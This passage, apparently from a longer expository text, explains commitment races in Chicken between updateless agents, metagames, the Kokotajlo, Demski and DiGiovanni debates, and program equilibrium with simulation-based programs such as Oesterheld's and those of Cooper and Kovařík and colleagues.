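Dai replied that a TDT agent can't always choose to use less computing power. If it tries, its opponents might make the same choice for the same reasons, or might not trust it because they can't simulate it. A player who doesn't have much computing power, and whose opponent knows this, avoids both problems.

The ten-dollar game partly supports Yudkowsky. If the agent had a policy of refusing a 9, and the human knew this, the human would no longer lead, even though neither player's computing power would have changed. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an agent that gives in to threats encourages others to make them, so it should respond only to offers it wants to encourage. But computing power still matters if the agent has no such policy. Once it has simulated the human and found a 9, refusing costs it $1 and gains nothing, unless it can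 still treat his number as depending on its policy.

Yudkowsky also argued that if both players want to move logically first, that is a strong reason to think neither will. He suggested that the solution might involve mixed strategies, as in games where players choose simultaneously, but he hadn't yet developed the idea.

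## Chicken between two updateless agents

Chicken is the standard example of a game in which both players want to move first. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, but if neither swerves, they crash. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

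Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other. Against a driver who swerves, going straight gets 5 instead of 0. Against a driver who goes straight, swerving gets −1 instead of −100. So there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the remaining equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, going straight gets 5 − 105q on average and swerving gets −q. These are equal when q is 5/104, or about 0.048. Each driver then loses about 0.05 points on average, and they crash about once in 433 games.

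If the leader commits to going straight, the follower swerves and the leader gets 5, the highest payoff in the table, so she has no reason to randomize. The follower gets −1. In Dai's turn-taking game, both players did better when the second player led, but in Chicken each driver wants to lead.

### Leading an updateful driver

Suppose that each driver can find out the other's policy, and that one is updateless and the other updateful. The updateful driver will adapt to whatever policy it finds, so the updateless driver gets 5 by going straight no matter what.

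The updateful driver could try to reverse the roles by tearing out its steering wheel where the other can see. But if the updateless driver's policy is to go straight even then, an updateful driver that knows this will keep its steering wheel and swerve, since crashing gets −100 and swerving gets −1. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, says that a UDT agent, which decides before updateful agents in logical time, can both bully them and refuse to give in to bullies.

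Two updateless drivers can't both have these advantages. Each may try to lead, assuming that the other will swerve in response if it goes straight, but neither policy actually depends on the other's. Demski compares them to two people who write their decisions on slips of paper at the same time without seeing each other's, which he considers a bad way to coordinate. Agents that use other theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can guess from experience what the other will do, whereas a UDT agent chooses its policy as if it had no such experience.

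DiGiovanni (2023) reaches the same conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. When both drivers avoid conditioning on each other's demands, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken, and the more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to go straight.

### The option of moving first

Demski first says that a UDT agent wants to move first in every game, then corrects this to wanting the option of moving first. The correction matters because moving first can hurt an agent, as in matching pennies. An agent that chooses its policy early can always choose to wait, so deciding early doesn't seem to hurt it.

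But each agent wants both to settle its policy before the other does, so that the other has to react, and to understand in detail how the other will react. These goals are hard to combine because understanding the other agent takes computation, and an updateless agent mustn't let the results influence its choice of policy. Demski calls the contest "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

The decision also becomes harder as the agents try to get ahead of each other. In Chicken there are two actions, four rules for responding to the other driver's action, 16 rules for responding to one of those rules with an action, and 65,536 for responding to one of those 16. An agent that wants others to take its policy into account must also decide quickly and in a way that they can predict, so it has less time to consider the additional options.

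The two agents also may not share a prior. When UDT coordinates an agent with itself, every instance of the agent starts from the same beliefs. Demski compares two separate agents to people in moral theories who choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Each agent is behind its own veil, however, and can't tell what the other's is like without looking out. People's beliefs often agree in practice because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. An updateless agent sets that learning aside, which removes the main reason to expect agreement. Demski suggests that agents might instead learn from experience how to be updateless. Priors built carefully in this way would be more likely to match, though he isn't sure that this would improve coordination.

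In the comments, Slepnev argued that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because the best way to play depends on who else exists. Another reader put this more formally, saying that if a game has several equilibria and players may aim for different ones, no strategy is best against everyone. Demski accepted this but thought it missed his complaint, which was that decision theory can at least define what is best for a single agent given its uncertainty, while the theory of Nash equilibrium assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. Two drivers who knew that would have no reason to race to commit first.

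### A model of the race

In a simple model, two agents can reason correctly from their priors and still crash. Each driver can bind itself to go straight before learning anything about the other, or it can wait. A driver that waits will swerve if it finds the other is bound. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who goes straight, so each gets 2 on average. Let r be the probability a driver assigns to the other binding itself blindly.

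| | Other binds | Other waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | −100 | 5 | 5 − 105r |
| Wait | −1 | 2 | 2 − 3r |

Binding is better than waiting when r is below 1/34, or about 2.9 per cent. A driver that puts r at 1 per cent expects 3.95 from binding and 1.97 from waiting, so it binds. If both drivers put r at 1 per cent, both bind and each gets −100.

| A thinks B will bind | B thinks A will bind | What they do | A gets | B gets |
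|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Both bind | −100 | −100 |
| 1% | 10% | A binds, B waits | 5 | −1 |
| 10% | 10% | Both wait | 2 on average | 2 on average |

In this model, a driver leads only if it is more confident than the other that its opponent will wait. This confidence need not come from greater intelligence or computing power. DiGiovanni distinguishes between a strategy that is optimal ex ante, given what the agent believes when it chooses, and one that turns out best ex post. When the drivers crash, both had strategies that were optimal ex ante. They could have discovered their mistake by studying each other first, but a driver that does this and then swerves is no longer leading.

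Making the crash worse doesn't necessarily prevent it. If each driver loses C points in a crash, binding is better when r is below 3/(C + 2). Raising C from 100 to 1,000 lowers this threshold from 2.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but each driver may also conclude that the other is now less likely to take the risk, which lowers r. The coin helps a little because it makes waiting worth more. If two drivers who waited had to play the randomised equilibrium instead, the threshold for C = 100 would rise to about 4.9 per cent.

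Logical dependence could help much more. Suppose a driver thinks that with probability s the other will reason exactly as it does and make the same choice, and that otherwise the other will wait. Binding is then worth 5 − 105s, while waiting is worth 2. The driver should wait if s is above 1/35, so a 3 per cent chance of facing a copy is enough to deter it from binding. But DiGiovanni points out that two agents can both use UDT without sharing a decision procedure. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other and use different approximations. An agent that expects its opponent to give way also has an incentive to make its own decision less correlated with the opponent's, if it can.

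### An agent that searches for proofs

One reader of Demski's post doubted that thinking longer could leave a UDT agent open to exploitation. The agent would swerve against a madman who never swerves. But if a clever opponent turned himself into a madman to exploit this, the agent's policy would affect that decision, and the agent could deter him by being willing to crash into opponents who do this.

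The reader proposed a variant of proof-based UDT to make the idea precise. For each action, the agent finds the highest number u for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get at least u", and it takes the action with the highest u. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least −1 against any opponent, while going straight guarantees only −100 unless the agent can prove "if I go straight, the other driver will swerve".

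| Opponent | Agent | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Swerves | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes straight | Swerves | −1 | 5 |
| Swerves if the agent goes straight | Goes straight | 5 | −1 |
| Goes straight if the agent would swerve against a madman | Swerves | −1 | 5 |
| A human who expects the agent to swerve | Swerves | −1 | 5 |

Against a copy, the agent can prove that both will do the same thing, so swerving guarantees 0. It can't prove that going straight gets 5, because finding such a proof would make it go straight, and it would get −100 when its copy did the same. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which is impossible if the agent's axioms prove only truths. The agent therefore swerves, although it can't prove that it will. If it could, it could also prove that going straight gets 5, for the same reason as in the choice between $5 and $10.

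The agent leads an opponent that responds to what the agent does in this game. It follows an opponent that never swerves, and also one that first checks how the agent would treat a madman. This last opponent bases its choice on the agent's general disposition, so the agent can't change the result by what it does in this game. The reader said such an opponent has to separate the agent from its environment.

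Another commenter asked what a human should do against this agent if it could simulate him. The commenter would go straight, expecting the agent to foresee this and swerve. The human then gets 5, like the human who writes 9 in the ten-dollar game. The commenter couldn't see how the proposed agent would carry out the promised retaliation, and attributed this to the agent's lack of logical updatelessness. Once the agent has proved that the human will go straight, it treats this as a fact.

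The reader who had proposed the agent replied that the human has a logical advantage because he assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. The human can therefore be sure that the agent won't go straight because of a false proof that he will swerve. The agent can't prove this about itself, so in this narrow sense the human predicts it better than it predicts itself. The reader then asked for a strategy that beats the agent without assuming that its axioms are consistent or separating it from its environment, and that also swerves against itself. Nobody in the exchange produced one. This limits the ways of exploiting the agent, but it still loses to the human because his assumption is true.

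### Levels of response

Perhaps an agent could secure the lead by reasoning at a higher level than its opponent. Diffractor (2021), in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, sorts strategies into levels according to what they respond to. A player at level 0 just acts, and a player at level 1 responds to the other player's action. At any level n from 2 upwards, a player responds to the other player's level n−1 strategy by choosing its own level n−2 strategy.

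| Level | What the player looks at | What it chooses | Example in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An action | Go straight |
| 1 | The other's action | An action | Do the opposite of the other driver |
| 2 | The other's level 1 strategy | An action | Tear out the steering wheel if the other would then swerve |
| 3 | The other's level 2 strategy | A level 1 strategy | Put a rock on the accelerator if this would frighten the other |
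| 4 | The other's level 3 strategy | A level 2 strategy | Ignore rocks on accelerators, so that nobody gains by using them |

When one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies always determine a pair of actions. Suppose A is at level 3 and B is at level 2. A looks at B's strategy and adopts the rule of going straight whatever B does. B looks at this rule and swerves. If B instead moves up to level 4, it can ignore A's rule for the same reason that A adopted it, and A has to swerve. In each case, the higher-level player gets 5.

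The method fails when both drivers are at the same level. Two drivers at level 2 each need a level 1 strategy to look at, and neither has one. One could give each driver both a level 2 strategy and a level 1 strategy, but then the result depends on whose level 2 strategy one starts with. If one applies A's level 2 strategy to B's level 1 strategy, A goes straight and B swerves, and starting with B's level 2 strategy reverses the outcome. A driver could also try to work out the other's level and go one higher, but two identical drivers who tried this would never finish.

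The hierarchy therefore describes leadership well but assumes which agent leads. Diffractor makes the same observation about UDT, which chooses a policy for an environment that responds to that policy. This works because the agent is one level above its environment, but it fails when the environment contains another agent of the same kind. With three players, the other two may still face each other at the same level after the highest one has chosen.

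Diffractor finds Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy better suited to equals. In this hierarchy, the two players' strategies at each level define a random process over the strategies one level down. Technical conditions ensure that this process settles into a single long-run distribution. A pair of strategies drawn from that distribution then defines the process for the next level down. The method extends to more than two players, but it generally makes the players' choices correlated, as if they could see the same random bits. It therefore assumes a shared source of randomness, which two agents in a race may not have.

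### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard developed an earlier theory of responses to responses in the 1960s. In his metagames, a player chooses a rule that specifies a strategy for each strategy the other player might choose. The other player can in turn choose a rule for responding to such rules, and so on. Howard used this to explain how cooperation could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

His construction can also make mutual swerving stable in Chicken. Suppose the row player's rule is to match the column player's action, and the column player's rule is to swerve if the row player's rule is to match, and to go straight otherwise. Both then swerve and get 0. If the row player adopts any other rule, the column player goes straight and the row player gets −1 at best. If the column player goes straight against the matching rule, both crash. So neither gains by changing only their own rule.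 The two outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves remain equilibria when the players choose among rules.

Howard's ideas led to conflict analysis, a method Fraser and Hipel published in 1984. Ille explains in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (2013) that players in this method anticipate how others will react before they change strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is about to defect foresees that the other will defect too, so mutual cooperation can be stable. Mutual swerving isn't stable in this way. If one driver switches to going straight, the other can't respond without causing a crash, so the threat of a response doesn't deter the switch. The method does count mutual swerving as stable by a weaker test, because both drivers might switch at once. Ille cautions readers to check whether this kind of stability is plausible in the game in question.

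Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* concludes from the theory that "to be rational in two-person games is usually to be a sucker". He finds similar breakdowns at the higher level, where players choose among rules. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that metagames don't resolve the underlying paradox that both players do better if both play irrationally.

### Bullies and cowards

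Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the trouble extends well beyond UDT. He defines "consequentialists" as agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and also a coward, because it adapts to whatever incentives others have set up, even maliciously. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does.

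Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean earlier in an agent's subjective timeline, rather than earlier by the clock. Agents learn about each other along these timelines, and at each point an agent submits to the commitments it has learned about so far. It therefore wants to make its own commitments before it learns more. Becoming updateless is one way to do this, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Consequentialists would benefit collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner.

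Even commitments that aren't aggressive can cause a disaster. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but they end up at war when they meet years later because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

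The two solutions can easily disagree. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, but B can't use more than $5. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets about $6.67 and B about $3.33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, their demands add up to about $11.67, which is more than the $10 available. Both are following a defensible principle, and each thinks the other is unfairly demanding too much.

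Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through, so they may not yet be wise in the relevant way. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to that resolution.

### Learning and strategic advantage

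Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, sees the race as one case of a more general trade-off. Suppose a driver's policy is to see what the other does and go straight only if the other swerves. If the other knows this, it will go straight and win. By making its action depend on the other's, the driver has given the other some control over what it does. But a driver committed to going straight whatever the other does will crash if the other also goes straight. With the payoffs above, that driver can get −100, while an updateful driver that sees the other's choice never gets less than −1.

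An agent can lose an advantage by thinking about the other driver's incentives as well as by observing, since both yield information it may come to regret having. Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve this problem. If the way the agent decides depends on what it has learned, others can exploit that dependence too, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless.

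Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can take in any information and react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that describing agents as scared of information had been a caricature. He restated the trade-off as how far an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. He thinks no rule answers this correctly for every set of beliefs. An agent has to answer it from its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

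This restatement is convincing for Chicken. In the model above, a driver that finds out the other has bound itself loses the lead only if its policy is to swerve when it finds out, so the knowledge alone does it no harm. Without that policy, it keeps the lead against a driver that would respond and crashes into one that wouldn't. Whether the policy is good depends on r.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would remove the trade-off. A more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks coordination is more like playing against the copy, because agents that get better at finding agreements also get better at finding ways to take a larger share.

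### Whether rational agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody demanded more than he considers fair, he would refuse often enough that the demand gained them nothing, so they would have no reason to rush to make it. He developed TDT partly because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about stories in which the agent that moves logically first gets $9 and the other gets $1, especially when the winner has less computing power.

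Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but his argument was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, and he wasn't confident that real artificial agents would be any wiser. He also noted that a would-be bully has good reason to commit if most agents it will meet are consequentialists, but that committing mostly gets it into fights if many of them refuse to be exploited. In the model, agents who won't give way count towards r even if they have no wish to bully anyone.

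Dai was less sure that a good solution exists. He wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and that everyone else seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai suggested that agents might simply have to race as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky conceded that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

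DiGiovanni explains why his suspicion about the Prisoner's Dilemma may not apply to Chicken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can agree to aim for mutual cooperation and only need a way to secure it. In Chicken, the drivers disagree about which outcome to aim for, so agents could secure cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma and still fight over who has to swerve.

He also questions the advice to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones. An agent that follows it can expect to avoid conflict only if nearly all other agents follow it too, or if they choose their policies in response to its own. But the agent has deliberately avoided choosing its policy in response to theirs, so that they can't exploit it. It can't be very confident that they haven't done the same and committed to a larger demand.

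DiGiovanni argues that competition may not weed out agents that make reckless demands, because how well a bargaining method works depends on whom the agent bargains with. Agents that have met different opponents, or that have different beliefs about future ones, may end up with different methods. He disputes the claim that rationality guarantees that agents will avoid catastrophic conflict, but he expects capable agents to avoid it in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a reckless one.

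### Ultimatums from rocks

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that capable agents don't need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it doesn't simulate its opponent first. It only has to finish before it reads the other's commitment, or before it has used so much computing power that the other can't simulate it. Two such agents each commit without knowing what the other has chosen, but both have had time to choose something moderate.

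The proposal needs more options than the two in Chicken, swerving and going straight, so each agent chooses how much of a pie to demand. The post suggests a rule to limit the damage if the demands add up to more than the whole pie. Suppose each agent demands 51 per cent. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If they start with 50 per cent each, the process ends when both have 47.

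The extra punishment removes a temptation to gamble. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope that the other had asked for only 30. If the agent was wrong, the other would reduce its share to 49 per cent, the most it could have got anyway. But the extra punishment also destroys much of the pie when demands overlap by a lot. Two agents who each demanded 60 per cent would end up with 20 per cent each, and two who each demanded two thirds would destroy the whole pie. The method therefore works only if the agents' guesses about each other are fairly accurate. The Chicken table has no small overlaps for the method to contain.

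An opponent that can't think is a harder problem. A rock carrying an ultimatum would not respond to punishment, so giving in seems best. But if agents give in to rocks, other agents have an incentive to become rocks. The post answers that real rocks have no power, and that a powerful rock must be the work of an intelligent agent. One should then deal with its maker, much as Yudkowsky asked who had written on the piece of cardboard.

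A commenter developed this answer, arguing that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to create the rock, and the rock itself doesn't have to understand the punishment. If unfair agents often turn themselves into rocks and hide the rocks' origins, others will learn to suspect every rock, and the disguise will stop working.

The Chicken payoffs show when this suspicion is worthwhile. Suppose a fraction g of opponents are genuine rocks, who would go straight whatever anyone did, and the rest would turn themselves into rocks only if others gave in to rocks. A driver who always gives in gets −1. A driver known never to give in gets −100 against genuine rocks and averages 2 against everyone else, for an overall average of 2 − 102g. Refusing to give in is better only if fewer than one in 34 opponents are genuine rocks, the same threshold as in the model of the race.

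Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw in the original argument. An agent could refuse rocks in general but make an exception for any opponent that became a rock before realising that the agent would do so. The exception saves the agent from crashing into such opponents, and it doesn't seem to encourage more of them, because it excludes anyone it influenced. An opponent could then still win by becoming a rock, as long as it did so without knowing that this would work. The author no longer claimed that agents could easily avoid the race, only that the rule for dividing the pie might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

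The author saw one possible way out. Even if an agent is far too complicated for a simpler opponent to simulate, its decision may rest on simple reasoning that the opponent can imagine. A policy of refusing could then influence even an opponent that knew very little about the agent.

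## Programs that read and simulate each other

The drivers in Chicken have to guess whether the other driver will respond to them, but programs that can read each other's code don't have to guess, because the code specifies how each program responds. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

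Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium in 2004 and proved which payoffs it allows, a type of result called a folk theorem, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Dai's payoffs, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so do outcomes that strongly favour either player. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates one time in five, the first averages 1 and the second 5.8, about as much as the second could extract by leading in Dai's turn-taking game.

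Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare code, like the cliquebots described earlier, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. These equilibria are fragile because any difference in the text, even an extra space, leads to defection. For example, the programs "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" express the same idea, but they defect against each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld tells Filan that the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is difficult if they write complicated programs independently.

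### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program could instead simulate how the other program plays against it and copy that move. This works if the players submit their programs in turn. The second player sees that the first program will copy their program's move, so they submit one that cooperates. The copier then leads, like the second player who matches the first move in Dai's game. But if both players submit copiers, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

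Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes this by adding one step. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result.

Suppose both players submit this program with e = 0.05. Each program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates the other player's program, which follows the same rule. This chain continues past n levels with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 0.6 per cent for n = 100. The average length is 1/e, or 20 levels, counting the real program and 19 simulations.

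The program at the deepest level of simulation cooperates without simulating anything. Each program above it copies the move of the one below, up to the program that is actually playing the game. Although the deepest level starts last, it finishes first and every other level depends on its result, so it acts as the first move. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating.

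Either player's program can make this first move. The first player's chain ends in their own program if it has an odd number of levels, which happens with probability 1/(2 − e), or about 51 per cent. The second player's real program runs a separate chain with its own random numbers, so neither player leads the other, even though each chain has an order.

Cooperating is the best response to Oesterheld's program as long as e is below 0.8. If another program cooperates with probability p against it, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, and the other program's average payoff is 1 + 5e + (4 − 5e)p. Always cooperating therefore yields 5, while always defecting yields 1 + 5e, or 1.25 when e is 0.05. The result depends only on how often the other program cooperates, so extra spaces in its code make no difference. Under Kosoy's rule with coin flips, the probability of cooperating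 depends on p in the same way, with e equal to 2^−m.

A smaller e makes defection less profitable but the chain longer. Oesterheld told Filan that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the depth of the chain at random, without running every level. But some opponents limit how long a simulation can run. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that gives its simulation one second to finish and defects if it runs out of time. Such a program would copy cooperation if it found any, but it may defect because the time limit comes first.

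Another possible weakness is that Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although defecting would get it a payoff of 6. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, one might as well defect. But a strategic opponent could choose at random from a list of programs, where the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that seems to be playing an unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation run by a program further down the list.

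Testing how a program plays against an unconditional cooperator isn't reliable either. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that cooperates with anyone who passes this test. An opponent can defeat it by recognising the unconditional cooperator, cooperating during the test and defecting in the real game.

### Programs that draw their place in time

Oesterheld's method is harder to use with more than two players. If a program stops with probability e and otherwise simulates both opponents, each call leads to 2(1 − e) more calls on average, or 1.9 when e is 0.05. The tenth level then has more than 600 simulations on average. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but that opponent might defect, and the simulation wouldn't show whether it was punishing the third player.

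In the method Cooper and colleagues propose, each program first works out how many rounds came before its own. It receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. Suppose e is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so there are three earlier rounds. The program simulates all the programs, giving them the list with its first three numbers removed. That list starts with 0.02, so they act immediately, which gives the first round. Removing only two numbers gives the second round, and removing one gives the third. The program then chooses its move in response to all three rounds. The simulations stop together because they share a list, and the program stores results to avoid repeating simulations.

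If a public source gives every player's program the same list of random numbers, the programs all simulate the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case. For a small enough e, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players can reach together, even by correlating their moves, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to. To do this, the programs may have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers.

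The theorem fails without a shared list of random numbers. For example, suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, though at most two pirates can do this. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. With shared random numbers, the other two pirates detect a defection in the same simulated round and both hire lawyers, so cooperation can be an equilibrium.

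With private random numbers, the first pirate can defect with probability 3/4 and make her choice the same in every round that another program simulates. Each of the other two then detects her with probability at most 3/4, and they detect her independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. She therefore averages at least 10.75. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating.

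Cooper and colleagues show that other simulation methods can't sustain full cooperation here either, if programs learn about each other only by running each other and don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Each program in effect occupies a random time step and can detect only deviations at earlier steps. A pirate can exploit this by defecting only when her program is at a late step. To deter her, the others would usually have to be at even later steps, but then one of them could do the same, so no choice of random time steps deters everyone.

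A fixed order can sometimes do better. In another of their games, a sender has $3, which she can keep or send to a receiver. Sending doubles the money to $6, and the receiver either keeps it all or returns $4. The programs described above can't sustain an exchange here without shared random numbers. But there is an equilibrium in which the receiver submits a program that always returns $4, and the sender submits one that runs the receiver's program twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4. The sender then gets $4 and the receiver $2.

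The sender needs the second run. If she checked only once, a receiver who kept everything with probability q would average 2 + 2q − 4q² dollars, which reaches $2.25 when q is one quarter. With two independent checks, he averages 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is never more than $2. The receiver's program is always at the first time step because it doesn't simulate anyone. The sender's program responds to it, so the receiver leads, although he decides what to do with the money only after she has sent it.

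### Paying to follow

Simulation is free in that exchange, but Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice, and then plays a best response, so choosing to simulate means choosing to be the follower.

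In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings. Bobble can instruct the assistant to cooperate, which earns both Alice and Bobble a profit, or to take her money. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

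| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble's assistant, Bobble would probably cheat her, so she walks out. Walking out is still an equilibrium when she can simulate, but there is also a better one. In it, Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble has it defect 7 per cent of the time. Bobble then averages $25,000 whether the assistant cooperates or defects, and Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts. If the assistant never defected, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would start cheating her.

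At any price between $0 and $20,000, Alice simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The price instead changes how often Bobble's assistant defects. At a price of c thousand dollars, it defects c per cent of the time, and Alice averages 25 − 1.25c thousand. She gains nothing at a price of $20,000, and above that she doesn't simulate.

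If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do so. Bobble would then be a Stackelberg leader who could commit only to a definite action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds in every game where simulation has a negative cost. Unlike the row player in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, such a leader can't gain from committing to a coin toss, because the follower knows how the coin will land.

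They also prove that simulation helps both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. Suppose that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to an action. Suppose also that whenever the simulator has several best responses, the other player gets the same payoff from each. Then, if the reduction is small enough, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any original equilibrium.

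In other games, simulation benefits one player at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain. But in one of their examples, the other player gains at her expense. In the original equilibrium, she gets 2 and he gets 1. When she is paid to simulate him, he commits to an action he would otherwise never choose, and her best response gets her only 1, apart from the payment, while he gets 2. She has made him the leader, much as the better predictor does with its opponent in the ten-dollar game.

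The same thing happens in Chicken. If one driver is paid to simulate the other, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the simulating driver swerves and the other goes straight. With the payoffs used earlier, the simulating driver gets −1, not counting the payment, instead of 5 in her best equilibrium or about −0.05 in the randomised one. Kovařík and colleagues note that whether simulation hurts her depends on which equilibrium the players would have reached without it.

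Simulation can harm both players. Suppose two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One would protect his share with a four-letter password. The other would not try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could cheaply simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation cost too much to use. In some other games, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost.

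These results assume that the simulated player can't tell a simulation from the real game and that the code is genuine. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that a player might supply fake code or change it afterwards, and that more capable AI agents might be harder to fool.

### Watching the same simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give both players a device that shows them a simulation of their own game before they act. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have just watched one know that they are in the real game, where their moves can no longer influence anyone, so they defect.

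They therefore make the simulation recursive, so that the simulated players first watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of not running another simulation. The players at the deepest level act first, without having seen anything. The players at each level above watch those below and then act, up to the real players, who have seen every simulated level. Only the real players' moves affect the payoffs, and the simulated players care only about those payoffs.

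Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to an ordinary repeated game in which the probability of another round equals the probability that the device runs another simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The proof relies on players not knowing which round is last. Any given round then has the same weight for them whether payoffs come from every round or only from the final one, once the total is scaled appropriately.

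Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in a simulation. A player who has to choose a move believes there is a 1 per cent chance that this is the real game. Defecting gets 6 if it is and leads to mutual defection, which gets 1, if it isn't, for an average of 1.05. Cooperating gets 5. In general, if r is the chance that the device refuses, defecting gets an average of 1 + 5r. Cooperation is therefore better when r is below 0.8, the same threshold as for e in Oesterheld's program.

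The real players see a simulated player's move on a screen, so the move influences them, and even a causal decision theorist who might be in a simulation has a reason to cooperate. This argument doesn't require a view about Newcomb's problem.

Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games applies, along with all its unfair equilibria. For example, one player could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The device orders the rounds, but the players still have to settle which strategies to use.

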